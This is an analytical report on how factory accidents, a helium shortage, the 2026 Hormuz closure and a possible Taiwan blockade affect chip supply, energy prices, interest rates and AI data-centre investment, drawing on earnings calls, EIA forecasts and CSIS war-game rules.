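| Renesas Naka, 2021 | Fire, 23 machines damaged | 14 weeks | about ¥17 billion ($156 million) of sales per month stopped |
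| TSMC, 2024 | Earthquake, power stayed on | 3 days | NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance |
| TSMC, 2025 | Earthquake near Tainan | days | NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance |

The length of a power cut is a poor predictor of how long recovery takes. Factories in Yokkaichi took about a month to recover from a 13-minute cut, while those in Hsinchu took about two weeks to recover from a four-day one. Recovery time seems to depend more on damage to machines and on whether a factory can keep its power on, as TSMC did in 2024.

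These recovery times are for getting machines running again, and deliveries take longer to recover. Chips from a wafer that Renesas started on the day its factory returned to full production would still have taken months to reach a carmaker.

### How cheap chips stopped car production

The Texas freeze and the Renesas fire both made an existing shortage worse. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed showrooms, and the foundries sold that capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales recovered within months, but when the carmakers tried to reorder, the foundries were full, and any new order would take months to produce.

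Most of the missing parts were simple chips made with old processes, such as the microcontrollers that run windows, brakes and engines, and many cost a few dollars. A car needs all of them, so manufacturers stopped assembly lines or parked nearly finished vehicles until the parts came. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would cut the industry's output by 7.7 million vehicles and its revenue by $210 billion that year. The lost revenue comes to about $27,000 per missing vehicle, thousands of times the price of a typical missing chip.

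Carmakers would have paid ten times the usual price for a $2 chip, but higher prices could not quickly increase the supply. The old production lines were already full, few companies wanted to build new ones for such cheap products, and carmakers need months to test a replacement chip for safety. Some carmakers left out features such as heated seats so they would need fewer chips.

Like a car, an AI server can be held up by a shortage of small chips. Its accelerators may cost tens of thousands of dollars each, but it can't run without the chips that control its power supply. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei named power-management chips as one of the few older products in strong demand. A conflict that stopped Taiwan's older fabs could therefore delay servers whose accelerators were made elsewhere.

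### Neon in 2022 and helium in 2026

Deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the older type, use neon in their lasers. Two Ukrainian companies supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion stopped both of them in March 2022. Neon prices rose several times over, but no large chipmaker reported halting production. The industry had built up stocks and found other suppliers after prices spiked in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. New producers also appeared, and by October 2022 SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon in South Korea.

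Helium looked harder to replace. Fabs use it mainly to move heat. In an etching machine, a thin layer of helium between the wafer and the plate beneath it carries heat away and keeps the wafer's temperature even. The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* also lists two other uses, detecting leaks and carrying other gases during etching. Other gases could cool a wafer, but Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found none that would be affordable.

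Qatar produces helium as a by-product of natural gas at Ras Laffan, where it also produces LNG, and ships it in insulated containers through Hormuz. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) put Qatar's 2025 output at 63 million cubic metres, or a little over 5 million a month, which was a third of the world's supply. Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan on 28 February, and production there stopped two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The closure of Hormuz also trapped containers that were already full. Closing Bab el-Mandeb alone would have lengthened the trip for helium bound for Europe, but it would not have stopped production or trapped the containers.

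Taiwan depended on Qatar more than any other large buyer did. Qatar supplied nearly 88% of the island's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, though that customs category may include gases other than helium. Barclays gave a lower figure, finding that 69% of Taiwan's helium came from the Gulf states in 2024, according to the EE Times article *What Hormuz Exposed About Our Semiconductor Supply Chain*. South Korea got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to the rating agency Fitch, cited in the same article.

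Early warnings about helium were alarming. EMSNow titled its article *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, and in late March *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) predicted shortages within a few weeks. The worry was reasonable because helium is hard to store. IDTechEx, a research firm, reports that containers lose about 1% of it a day. If a stock leaks at that rate while a fab draws on it steadily, helium that would otherwise last N days lasts only 100 × ln(1 + N/100) days. A 30-day stock lasts 26 days, but a 180-day stock lasts only 103, so holding a large reserve at the fab wastes a lot of helium.

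The expected helium shortage at chip factories never came. *Helium stocks of South Korea's chipmakers to last until June, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from the end of March, gave the first sign that Korean stocks were larger than the warnings had assumed. In June, Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* explained that spot prices more than doubled early in the war, but chipmakers buy most of their helium on long-term contracts and can afford to pay more than almost any other buyer. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply-chain specialist at Moody's, told them that chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium.

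Before the war, chipmakers used 25 of every 100 units of helium and everyone else used 75. Losing Qatar's supply left 67 units. Chipmakers could still get all 25 if other users, such as hospitals, laboratories, welders and balloon sellers, cut their use from 75 units to 42.

Other buyers did not have to give up that much, because gas companies had helium stored in underground salt caverns, which hold the gas far better than containers do. Linde, the largest industrial-gas company, opened one in Texas in 2025 with a capacity of more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres). If the cavern was full, it held more helium than Qatar produces in a year. Air Products, another supplier, also supplied customers from a cavern in Texas.

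American helium replaced much of what Taiwan had bought from Qatar. By July the United States was the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Recycling had already reduced the amount Taiwan needed to import. Taiwan's economics ministry told Taiwan News that fabs recycle most of their helium and use new supplies only to top it up. If a fab recovers 80% of its helium, for example, it buys only a fifth of what it uses, so losing half its deliveries cuts its total supply by 10%.

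Higher helium prices had a small effect on profit. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reported that GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected them to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. That is $5 million for every $1 billion of sales.

Petroni and Orru wrote when Qatar was preparing to resume shipments and Iran and the United States were negotiating. But the strait was nearly shut again in July, and other countries had also begun to restrict helium exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April, and China banned exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risk to ease soon.

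Qatari helium exports were still severely curtailed in late October, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. The disruption had therefore lasted at least eight months, far longer than any two-week deadline. The United States added helium to its list of critical materials in October, two years after it finished selling its national reserve. The disruption affected at least one smaller American chipmaker. Marketplace reported that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, in Minnesota, was rationing deliveries.

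### Gas for Taiwan's power stations

Taiwan also lost LNG from Ras Laffan. This loss was more urgent because the island stores only enough LNG for 12 days of use. The 22 Qatari cargoes due in March and April were about a third of its supply. With the other shipments still arriving, the stored LNG would have lasted about 36 days. The government used that time to buy cargoes elsewhere.

By mid-April, Taiwan had secured enough LNG to last through at least May, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the company's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A later estimate, reported by Bloomberg, had the supply lasting through September. The war had not cut off Taiwan's coal, and Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock*, written for investors, reported that the island was restarting idle coal plants.

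Taipower's fuel bill rose by NT$120 billion. The government sets electricity prices in Taiwan, so the state company can carry part of such a cost instead of charging it to customers at once. Even if Taipower had passed on the whole increase in proportion to use, TSMC's share would have been a tenth, or about NT$12 billion for the full year. That is less than 1% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter alone, which was NT$1,494 billion.

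### Whether chip output fell

Chipmakers all said they were safe, but they have an incentive to reassure their customers. In April TSMC said it bought helium from suppliers in several regions, held a safety stock and expected no near-term effect on its operations. It also warned that some gases and chemicals would probably cost more. In its prepared remarks in July, TSMC did not mention helium or LNG.

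TSMC's results are better evidence than its statements. TSMC (2026) reported that revenue fell 1.1% from March to April. But revenue for the second quarter as a whole was $40.2 billion, 12% more than in the first. It then rose to $46.72 billion in the third quarter, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026), which was above the top of the range that TSMC had forecast in July. The profit margin slipped that quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed this to the new 2 nm process.

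Revenue can rise without any increase in output if a company raises its prices or sells more expensive chips, and TSMC was selling more expensive chips. But it also reported using a larger share of its capacity in both the first and second quarters, whereas a company short of helium would be more likely to leave machines idle.

TSMC might have grown even faster with normal helium supplies, but any effect was too small to show in its forecasts. In April it expected revenue for the year to grow by more than 30% in dollar terms, and in July by slightly more than 40%. Wei said in April that supply was very tight, but he described a struggle to get equipment sooner.

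SK Hynix gave much the same account. Its finance chief said in April that the company had diversified its suppliers and built up enough helium and bromine, another chipmaking material that South Korea gets mostly from the Middle East. Its operating margin for the first quarter was a record 72%, according to Oninvest's *Key supplier Nvidia quintuples profits despite war and raw material shortages*. The war covered only the last month of that quarter, so the second quarter is more informative. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory, in the second quarter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can SK hynix Quell the 'AI Bubble' With Record Results?* (2026). Memory was scarce throughout 2026, but AI demand is enough to explain that without a helium shortage.

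The evidence for Samsung is less direct. South Korea's industry minister ruled out disruption in the first half of the year, and in April Samsung signed up Air Products to supply gases to one of its Korean plants. Neither fact shows how much Samsung produced. But a cut at the world's largest memory maker during a memory shortage would have moved prices at once and been hard to hide. As late as November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

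*What Hormuz Exposed About Our Semiconductor Supply Chain* reports that shipments of precision measuring instruments from Munich to fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States were running late in April because the war had cut air cargo capacity through the Gulf's airports. The article doesn't give the length of the delays, and it was written by an employee of the company that sells the instruments. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its plans to add capacity.

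### Gelsinger's 90 days

The 2026 shortage led to an argument about what would happen if Taiwan lost all power. In July Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, told the All-In podcast that China could cause an economic crisis worse than the Great Depression by cutting off the island's energy. "When you turn off a fab, it doesn't come back on for 90 days," he said, as quoted in Benzinga's *Ex-Intel CEO Warns China-Induced Taiwan Blackout Could Trigger a Crisis*.

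Taiwan's economics ministry replied within days, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). It said that nearly all of the island's chip companies had kept operating after the earthquakes of 1999 and 2024, although some production lines were temporarily affected. It added that Taiwan had kept up its chip deliveries during the pandemic and now bought oil and gas from more countries. It also said that Taipower had a reserve margin (spare generating capacity) of more than 10% on 342 days of 2025.

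Gelsinger's figure of 90 days is too long as a general rule for restarting a fab. Yokkaichi took about a month to recover from an unplanned power cut, and Samsung's Austin fab took six weeks. Even Renesas, with 23 damaged machines, restarted part of its production in 29 days. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of when customers would get chips again. If a blackout ruined most of the wafers in process, a leading-edge fab could have its machines running in a month and still ship almost nothing for another three months.

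The ministry's examples don't address the warning either. It described 1999 too favorably, since the Hsinchu park had no power for days, and TSMC never lost power in 2024. Ships and planes kept serving Taiwan during the pandemic. A reserve margin measures generating capacity on the assumption that power stations have fuel, but Gelsinger was imagining that China would cut off the fuel. Buying gas from more countries helps when one stops exporting, as Qatar did, but all the gas still has to reach the same three ports.

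Both sides also relied on cases in which the rest of the world could help. Within days, the Texas grid had fuel again and crews reconnected Samsung. Suppliers flew quartz parts to Hsinchu, carmakers sent their own staff to Naka, and in 2026 American helium could cross the Pacific to Taiwan. Under a blockade, Taiwan could run out of fuel, and no such help could get in. TSMC would have to make do with the spare parts, gases and engineers already on the island.

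An island-wide blackout would also make repairs slower because it would shut down all of Taiwan's fabs at about the same time. Each of the earlier power cuts and fires hit one site or one city, so equipment makers could serve that customer first. Renesas needed 23 machines repaired or replaced, and took 14 weeks to recover even with a great deal of help. A large modern fab has more than a thousand machines. If only a few per cent of the machines in Taiwan's fabs failed to restart, their makers would face hundreds of urgent repairs at once, and could not begin most of them until the blockade ended.

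## What 2026 prices and investment show about energy costs and AI construction

Chip factories kept running through 2026, so the closures could hurt AI in the United States mainly by raising prices and reducing the money available for construction. An oil shock makes fuel more expensive, which pushes up inflation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then tends to raise interest rates, which makes loans more expensive and often lowers share prices. Companies that build data centres with borrowed or investors' money then have less to spend. A fuel shortage can also raise American data centres' electricity bills more directly, if the power stations that supply them burn that fuel.

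The early steps did happen in 2026. Oil at one point cost almost twice as much as it had in January, inflation rose, and the Fed raised rates. But US natural gas got cheaper, and AI construction did not visibly slow.

### Oil prices

In February the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, forecast that Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, would average $58 a barrel in 2026, down from $69 in 2025. Nine days after the war began, Brent was at $94.

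The oil price was back to $69 on 2 July, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, but three weeks later it reached $105. The August edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) attributes the rise to renewed attacks on tankers in Hormuz and the Houthi threat to Saudi exports through Bab el-Mandeb. Arab News' *Bab Al-Mandab Strait blockade* (2026) focused on the Houthis when it reported that oil had hit $100 for the first time since May.

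Hormuz was probably the larger cause of the $36 rise in Brent. Attacks there resumed on 7 July, almost two weeks before the Houthi ban. Behrouz Bakhtiari, who studies supply chains at McMaster University, told Beattie (2026, *What's at stake as Houthi rebels threaten new chokehold*) that sending Saudi oil to Asia through Suez and around Africa adds about $5 a barrel, much less than the rise in Brent. The EIA also did not assume that the ban had stopped any oil production. Some of the rise surely came from fear that the second strait would close completely, but it's hard to say how much.

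The Red Sea route mattered more in September, when attacks on the Saudi pipeline temporarily stopped oil from reaching Yanbu, which had been exporting more than 5 million barrels a day. Brent peaked at $131 on 15 September and averaged $114 for the month, $23 more than in August, according to the EIA's October edition. The pipeline was partly working again by 22 September. Losing the pipeline is worse for oil supply than losing Bab el-Mandeb, because tankers can still leave Yanbu to the north when the strait is closed. September's prices are therefore closer to a worst case for the Red Sea route, at least while Hormuz is also constrained.

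Oil was most expensive in the autumn, although the Gulf had lost the most production in the spring. Producers there had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day in May and only 4.8 million in September. Buyers got through the spring by drawing down their stocks, which the EIA estimates fell by 4.2 million barrels a day in the second quarter, so they had less in reserve later. Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti* reports that October's average of $124 was the highest since July 2022 after adjusting for inflation. A long closure can evidently do more damage in its eighth month than in its second, even if more oil is getting out.

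Brent fell in November and closed at $95.43 on 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). It had jumped more than $4 the day before, as tankers struck mines in Hormuz. Even so, Gulf oil exports had stayed above 80% of their prewar level in November, and analysts at the Dutch bank ING expected a growing oil surplus in 2027, according to Pan's *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (2026).

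| Date in 2026 | Brent, dollars a barrel | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, average | 67 | Before the war | EIA |
| 9 March | 94 | Hormuz effectively closed | EIA |
| 2 July | 69 | After the US-Iran memorandum | EIA |
| 23 July | 105 | New attacks in Hormuz, Houthi ban | EIA |
| August, average | 91 | Both straits constrained | EIA |
| 15 September | 131 | Saudi pipeline out of action | EIA |
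| October, average | 124 | Low stocks, attacks on tankers | Anadolu Ajansı |
| 2 December | 95 (futures) | Mines in Hormuz | AsiaOne |

### Inflation and interest rates

US petrol averaged $3.10 a gallon in 2025 and $4.35 in September 2026. Diesel reached $6.29, and the increase spread to other prices because trucks, trains and building machinery run on it. In April, several Fed officials had already noticed higher shipping prices and airfares, according to the minutes reproduced in TrendMacro's *Data Insights* (2026).

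The Fed aims for 2% inflation. Its preferred measure rose from 2.8% in February to an estimated 3.5% in March, as reported in Fox Business' *High energy prices risk keeping inflation above 2% target, concerning Fed policymakers*. Consumer prices, a different measure, were 3.7% higher in September than a year earlier, according to NPR's *Fed holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains stubborn* (2026).

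The Fed kept its main interest rate at 3.5 to 3.75% in the spring. In September it raised the rate for the first time in more than three years, to between 3.75 and 4%. It held the rate in October, though two of the committee's 12 members voted to raise it again. Nearly all Fed officials expected another rise in December, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). By the end of November traders were betting on one too, according to Fitzgerald's *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening* (2026).

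Officials blamed those rate increases on tariffs and the AI boom as well as the war. Newsquawk (2026), summarising the June minutes, reported that most participants thought the economy was growing beyond its capacity, partly because of AI investment, and that this could make inflation more persistent. NPR found that data-centre builders were bidding up the prices of construction materials and electronic equipment. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, was less worried. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he argued in October that rising productivity lets the economy grow faster without inflation. If most of the committee is right, AI companies caused part of the increase in their own borrowing costs, and would have faced some increase even without the war.

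The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also said in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* that the war was hurting energy importers while demand for AI was helping countries in the technology supply chain. The IMF cut its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.1% to 3%, as CP24 (2026) reported, but left its US forecast at 2.3%, slightly above growth in 2025. Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026) attributes American resilience to domestic energy production and AI investment.

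That forecast now looks too optimistic about oil. According to Industrial Distribution's *IMF Expects World Economy to Grow a Sluggish 3% This Year*, it assumed that Hormuz would reopen in July and that trade through it would be normal by the following March. The IMF noted that futures prices at the time implied an average oil price of about $78 for the year. By November, the EIA expected about $97 for Brent.

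The forecast for US economic growth in 2026 in the EIA's outlooks fell from 2.4% in February, before the war, to 2.1% in October, after prices had risen again. The forecast for 2027 rose from 2.0% to 2.6%. If the war explained the whole change, it would have reduced growth by 0.3 percentage points in 2026, with a recovery the next year. Tariffs, interest rates and AI spending also affected the forecasts, so this is only a rough guide to the loss.

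### Share prices

Shares fell when the war began, and foreign shares fell further than American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) also said in the minutes of its March meeting that the dollar's reputation as a safe currency and America's position as a net energy exporter had supported the dollar. By the end of April, share prices had more than recovered their losses (Federal Reserve, *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2026).

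The initial drop is decent evidence of what investors thought of the war, because little else of that size happened in the same days. The recovery is harder to interpret, because by June the Federal Reserve was listing the war, solid economic data, higher inflation and AI investment as influences on asset prices. Investors may have decided that the war mattered less than they had feared, or they may have become more excited about AI for unrelated reasons.

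The recovery matters more than its cause to companies raising money, because a firm that wanted to sell shares to pay for a data centre had to either wait less than two months or accept a lower price. Rising share prices also supported spending by richer households later in the year, according to NPR. That spending helped the profits that the largest technology companies use to pay for much of their construction.

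### Why US electricity did not follow oil

American power stations burn very little oil. In the EIA's October outlook, gas supplies 40% of US electricity in 2026, nuclear 18%, coal 16%, wind 11%, solar 8% and hydropower 6%. Everything else, including oil, supplies about 1%. An oil shock therefore can't raise American power prices much unless it also raises the price of gas.

Gas became more expensive in Europe and Asia, which had lost Qatar's LNG, but cheaper in the United States. Before the war, the EIA expected the main US gas price, at the Henry Hub pipeline junction in Louisiana, to average $4.31 per million British thermal units in 2026. By October, it had lowered its forecast to $3.48.

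The difference comes from the export terminals, which liquefy the gas and were already near capacity. The United States exported 17.9 billion cubic feet a day in March, the second-highest figure on record, and the EIA said that capacity was limiting further growth, as S&P Global reported. Once every terminal is full, higher bids from abroad cannot increase exports, so they raise exporters' profits but have little effect on what American power stations pay for gas.

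The gas export terminal at Freeport, Texas, began maintenance on 10 July, just as fighting in Hormuz drove foreign gas prices back to levels last seen in early April. Gas that Freeport would have exported went into storage instead, and the EIA cut its third-quarter gas price forecast by 50 cents, to $2.87. Expensive oil also helped a little, because many American oil wells produce gas as well. In March the EIA predicted that more oil drilling would add to gas supply in 2027.

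Warm weather also held down natural gas prices, which made the war look less costly than it would have in a cold year. A mild February left more gas in storage than the EIA had expected, and a warm start to November led the agency to cut its winter forecast by 16% in a month, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026).

This protection will weaken as companies build more terminals. US LNG exports were 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, and the EIA forecasts 18 billion for 2026 and 19 billion for 2027. If terminals ever have spare capacity, foreign buyers will compete directly with American power stations for gas, and a closure of Hormuz will raise American electricity bills.

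The EIA expects wholesale electricity to average $52 per megawatt-hour in 2026, 11% more than in 2025, and attributes the rise mainly to a winter storm and a hot summer. Regional differences support that explanation, because a worldwide fuel shock would not push prices so far in opposite directions within one country. The EIA forecasts a rise of 41% in PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, and a fall of 23% in the Northwest.

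### What power costs a data centre

A 1-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours). At $60 per megawatt-hour, a little above the national wholesale average, that costs about $526 million. A 50% price rise would add about $263 million.

The chips and buildings cost far more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. This section uses the lower total and assumes that the Nvidia equipment lasts five years and the remaining $15 billion of buildings and equipment lasts twenty.

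| Yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt site | Normal power price | Power price up 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment ($35 billion over 5 years) | $7.00 billion | $7.00 billion |
| Buildings and other equipment ($15 billion over 20 years) | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Electricity | $0.53 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Total | $8.28 billion | $8.54 billion |

Electricity is about 6% of the yearly cost, so a 50% increase in its price would raise that cost by about 3%. An owner would lose as much by leaving the finished site idle for 12 days. A 5% increase in the price of the Nvidia equipment would add more, $350 million a year.

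Huang sells the chips, so he has some interest in making them seem like the main expense, but the conclusion doesn't depend on his exact number. If the capital cost were halved, electricity would still be only about 12% of the total. Its share would be larger for an owner who kept old chips running for ten years.

The table leaves out interest. For a company about to borrow, an oil shock threatens to raise interest costs much more than the power bill. If the owner borrowed the whole $50 billion, each additional percentage point of interest would cost $500 million a year, nearly as much as all the site's electricity. A quarter-point rise like the one in September would cost $125 million a year if lenders passed it on in full. Long-term loans don't follow the Fed's rate exactly, and owners who borrowed earlier at a fixed rate pay nothing extra.

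### AI investment in US growth

If the closures had stopped AI construction, the damage to the US economy would have depended on how much of its growth comes from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'*, quotes the view that AI is "the number one source of growth for the U.S. economy". Economists disagree widely about the size of that contribution, mainly because so much of the equipment is imported.

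Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces. Statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. When an American company buys a $3.5 million server rack made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $3.5 million, so GDP does not change. Work done in the United States, such as pouring concrete, wiring buildings and writing software, does add to GDP.

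The two ways of counting gave very different answers for 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of the year. That category is broader than AI, and his figure did not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, took imports into account and said AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

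As a rough illustration, suppose AI investment rises by $250 billion in 2026 in a US economy of $31 trillion. That increase is 0.8% of GDP, or about 35% of the year's growth if the IMF's 2.3% forecast is right. If $150 billion of the increase is imported equipment, the part produced in the US is $100 billion, which is 0.3% of GDP and about 14% of growth.

The smaller number is usually better for judging a shock. If chips stopped arriving, investment would fall, but so would imports, and GDP would lose only the American work that could not go ahead without the chips. The smaller number can still understate the American part, because the price of an imported server can include the profit of the American company that designed its chips. Subtracting the full price removes that profit too, unless statisticians record it elsewhere. Neither figure includes spending by households whose AI shares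 have gone up, which could reverse quickly if share prices fell.

### Whether AI companies built less

AI companies were already short of computing capacity when the war began. According to Stratechery, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all described more demand than they could serve in their third-quarter 2025 reports, and Google expected the shortage to last through 2026. Weeks before the war, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

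Chip orders are a good sign of whether the companies held to such plans. In July, more than four months into the war, TSMC raised its revenue forecast for the year. In its October statement, the Fed's rate-setting committee called capital investment "robust". "The A.I. companies don't care what interest rate they have to pay," Dan North, an economist at the insurer Allianz Trade, told NPR that month.

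North's remark fits a company like Google, which can pay for a lot of construction from its profits, better than it fits a developer that borrows to build and then rents the site out. Fed officials warned in their October minutes about fast-growing debt and opaque financing behind AI investment, according to ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026). Eastmoney's *美联储10月会议纪要* (2026) reported that most officials who voted to hold rates first wanted to see whether AI demand would last and how financing conditions changed.

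Companies disagreed about what was holding them back, but energy prices were not among their main complaints. In January 2026, cloud companies told TSMC's C.C. Wei that chips were their bottleneck and that they had begun arranging their electricity five or six years earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked powered buildings. They can both be right, since a company may be short of chips in one place and of grid connections in another. Nadella's problem was getting a connection at all, and the closure of a distant strait would do little to make that harder.

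The clearest delay to AI construction in 2026 had a domestic cause. On 3 August the governor of Texas paused new data-centre development to collect more information about projects under review. In response, the EIA cut its forecast for growth in Texas electricity demand in 2027 from 14% to 6%. The war prompted no comparable cut. Lichtenberg also reports that voters rejected data centres in the November midterm elections.

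The closures may still have had an effect. Demand for AI was growing so fast that a company could have planned to spend 60% more, settled for 50% because of the war, and still reported a record year. The Fed's staff had the same trouble with the economy as a whole, and named the Middle East conflict and the effects of AI as the main reasons their forecasts were uncertain (Kitco, 2026).

Changes in plans are more informative than levels of spending. TSMC raised its forecast after the shock, so if the war reduced orders, something else must have increased them by more. The timing of construction is still a reason for caution, because companies order chips months in advance and a large data centre takes a year or more to build. Much of the work in 2026 therefore followed decisions made before the war. The Fed did not raise rates until September, so if expensive loans discourage AI construction,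 most of the effect would appear in 2027.

### Data centres in the Gulf

In the first days of the war, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage where sprinklers had put out fires. It advised customers to move their work to other regions.

These were ordinary cloud data centres, but the Emirates had also planned to become one of the main locations for AI outside the United States and China. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Cheap energy was a large part of the appeal. By the figures above, free electricity would save such a site about 6% of its yearly costs. That would do little to offset a serious risk of losing $35 billion of chips to a missile, or the higher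 interest and insurance costs that come with that risk.

Postponing a project in the Gulf does not necessarily reduce the world's AI compute. While chips are scarce, another customer will take any that Abu Dhabi cannot use, provided it has a building with power ready for them. The Gulf loses the investment, and the owner may lose months finding another site. A conflict over Taiwan, by contrast, would leave data centers in Virginia and Texas with no new chips to install.

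## What war games and expert scenarios show about a Taiwan conflict

Nobody has shipping or factory records from a Taiwan conflict, so researchers use war games to study one. Players take the roles of the governments or commanders involved and choose their moves, the organisers' rules determine what happens, and the players move again.

The rules of a war game shape much of its result. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes the rules for 26 games that CSIS ran on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In those games, a destroyer's interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping an older cruise missile, so a missile gets past two interceptors 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). CSIS based damage to merchant ships on records from the 1980s war between Iran and Iraq, when Exocet missiles sank 8% of the merchant ships they hit and left 28% not worth repairing.

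Chance decides the outcome of each attack, so the same moves can lead to different results. Organisers therefore play many games and change one assumption at a time, such as whether Japan lets the United States fight from bases in Japan. In other studies, experts write a scenario and work out its consequences without players. This is quicker, but the results depend even more on the starting assumptions.

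### The CSIS blockade games

The CSIS games are set in 2028. China can use four levels of force: its coast guard boards and seizes ships without firing, its navy uses submarines and mines, its forces openly attack ships at sea, or it widens the war to Taiwan itself and US bases. CSIS calls all four a blockade, including the coast guard boardings that others would call a quarantine. The other side also has four levels: Taiwan keeps its forces near the coast, Taiwan sends them further out, the United States fights only around Taiwan, or the United States also strikes mainland China.

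In 21 games, staff set both sides' escalation levels in advance and played through 20 simulated weeks, one week at a time. In the other five, about 50 outside experts, many of them retired generals and admirals, could choose whether to escalate or back down. Those games covered only three to five weeks, because senior people will spend about six hours on a war game.

Each simulated week has three steps. CSIS first works out how many ships are available. It assumes that ordinary shipping lines stop serving Taiwan, so crews in Japan have to move cargo onto ships that Taiwan or the United States controls. In the second step, those ships sail about 70 miles from the last Japanese island to Taiwan while China tries to seize or sink them. Finally, CSIS uses a model to estimate the electricity, factory output and living conditions that the delivered cargo can support.

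### When the fuel runs out

Before playing, CSIS calculated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan at all.

| Week | Fuel that has run out | Electricity, share of normal | Chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | close to 100% | Running |
| 3 | Gas | 73% | Running, while most other manufacturing halves |
| 9 | Gas and coal | 24% | Almost all stopped |
| 21 | Gas, coal and oil | 17% | Stopped |

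The order in which supplies run out is more reliable than the exact weeks. In its own *Report Launch* (2025), CSIS estimated that oil would run out in week 26 instead of week 21. Food lasts until about week 36, long after electricity fails.

Chip factories survive the loss of gas because the rules give them electricity before other industries. But when Taiwan's electricity supply falls to 40% of normal, the model limits chip and electronics makers to 56% of their usual power to protect homes. When supply falls to 20%, they get only 8%.

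Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, expects Taiwan to do the opposite. He helped run a similar exercise for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank. In FDD's *Power Under Pressure* (2025), he said Taiwan's president would be wise to cut power to industry before homes and hospitals, because a chip shortage would make Taiwan's crisis the world's problem. If he is right, fabs could lose power in the third week instead of the ninth. FDD's *Maritime Protection of Taiwan’s Energy Vulnerability* (2025) adds that the armed forces would also compete for energy, and warns that a shortage for industry, civilians or the military could lead Taiwan to submit.

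The CSIS timetable also somewhat overstates supply. It includes Taiwan's last nuclear reactor, which closed as CSIS was finishing the study and which Cancian puts at 6% of capacity. Subtracting that from the 24% in week 9 leaves about 18%, roughly what the chip industry alone normally uses. An earlier CSIS study, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), also predicted that China would bombard the stockpiles in the most likely blockade scenarios, which would make the fuel run out sooner.

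Preparation changes the timing by weeks. With two extra weeks of fuel and a rationing plan, chip output halves in week 12 and most of the economy shuts down in week 18. In a scenario with no nuclear power, less coal, and more gas and renewables, this happens in weeks 3 and 7. That scenario may be closer to Taiwan's actual situation, since Taiwan has closed its reactors and plans to burn less coal.

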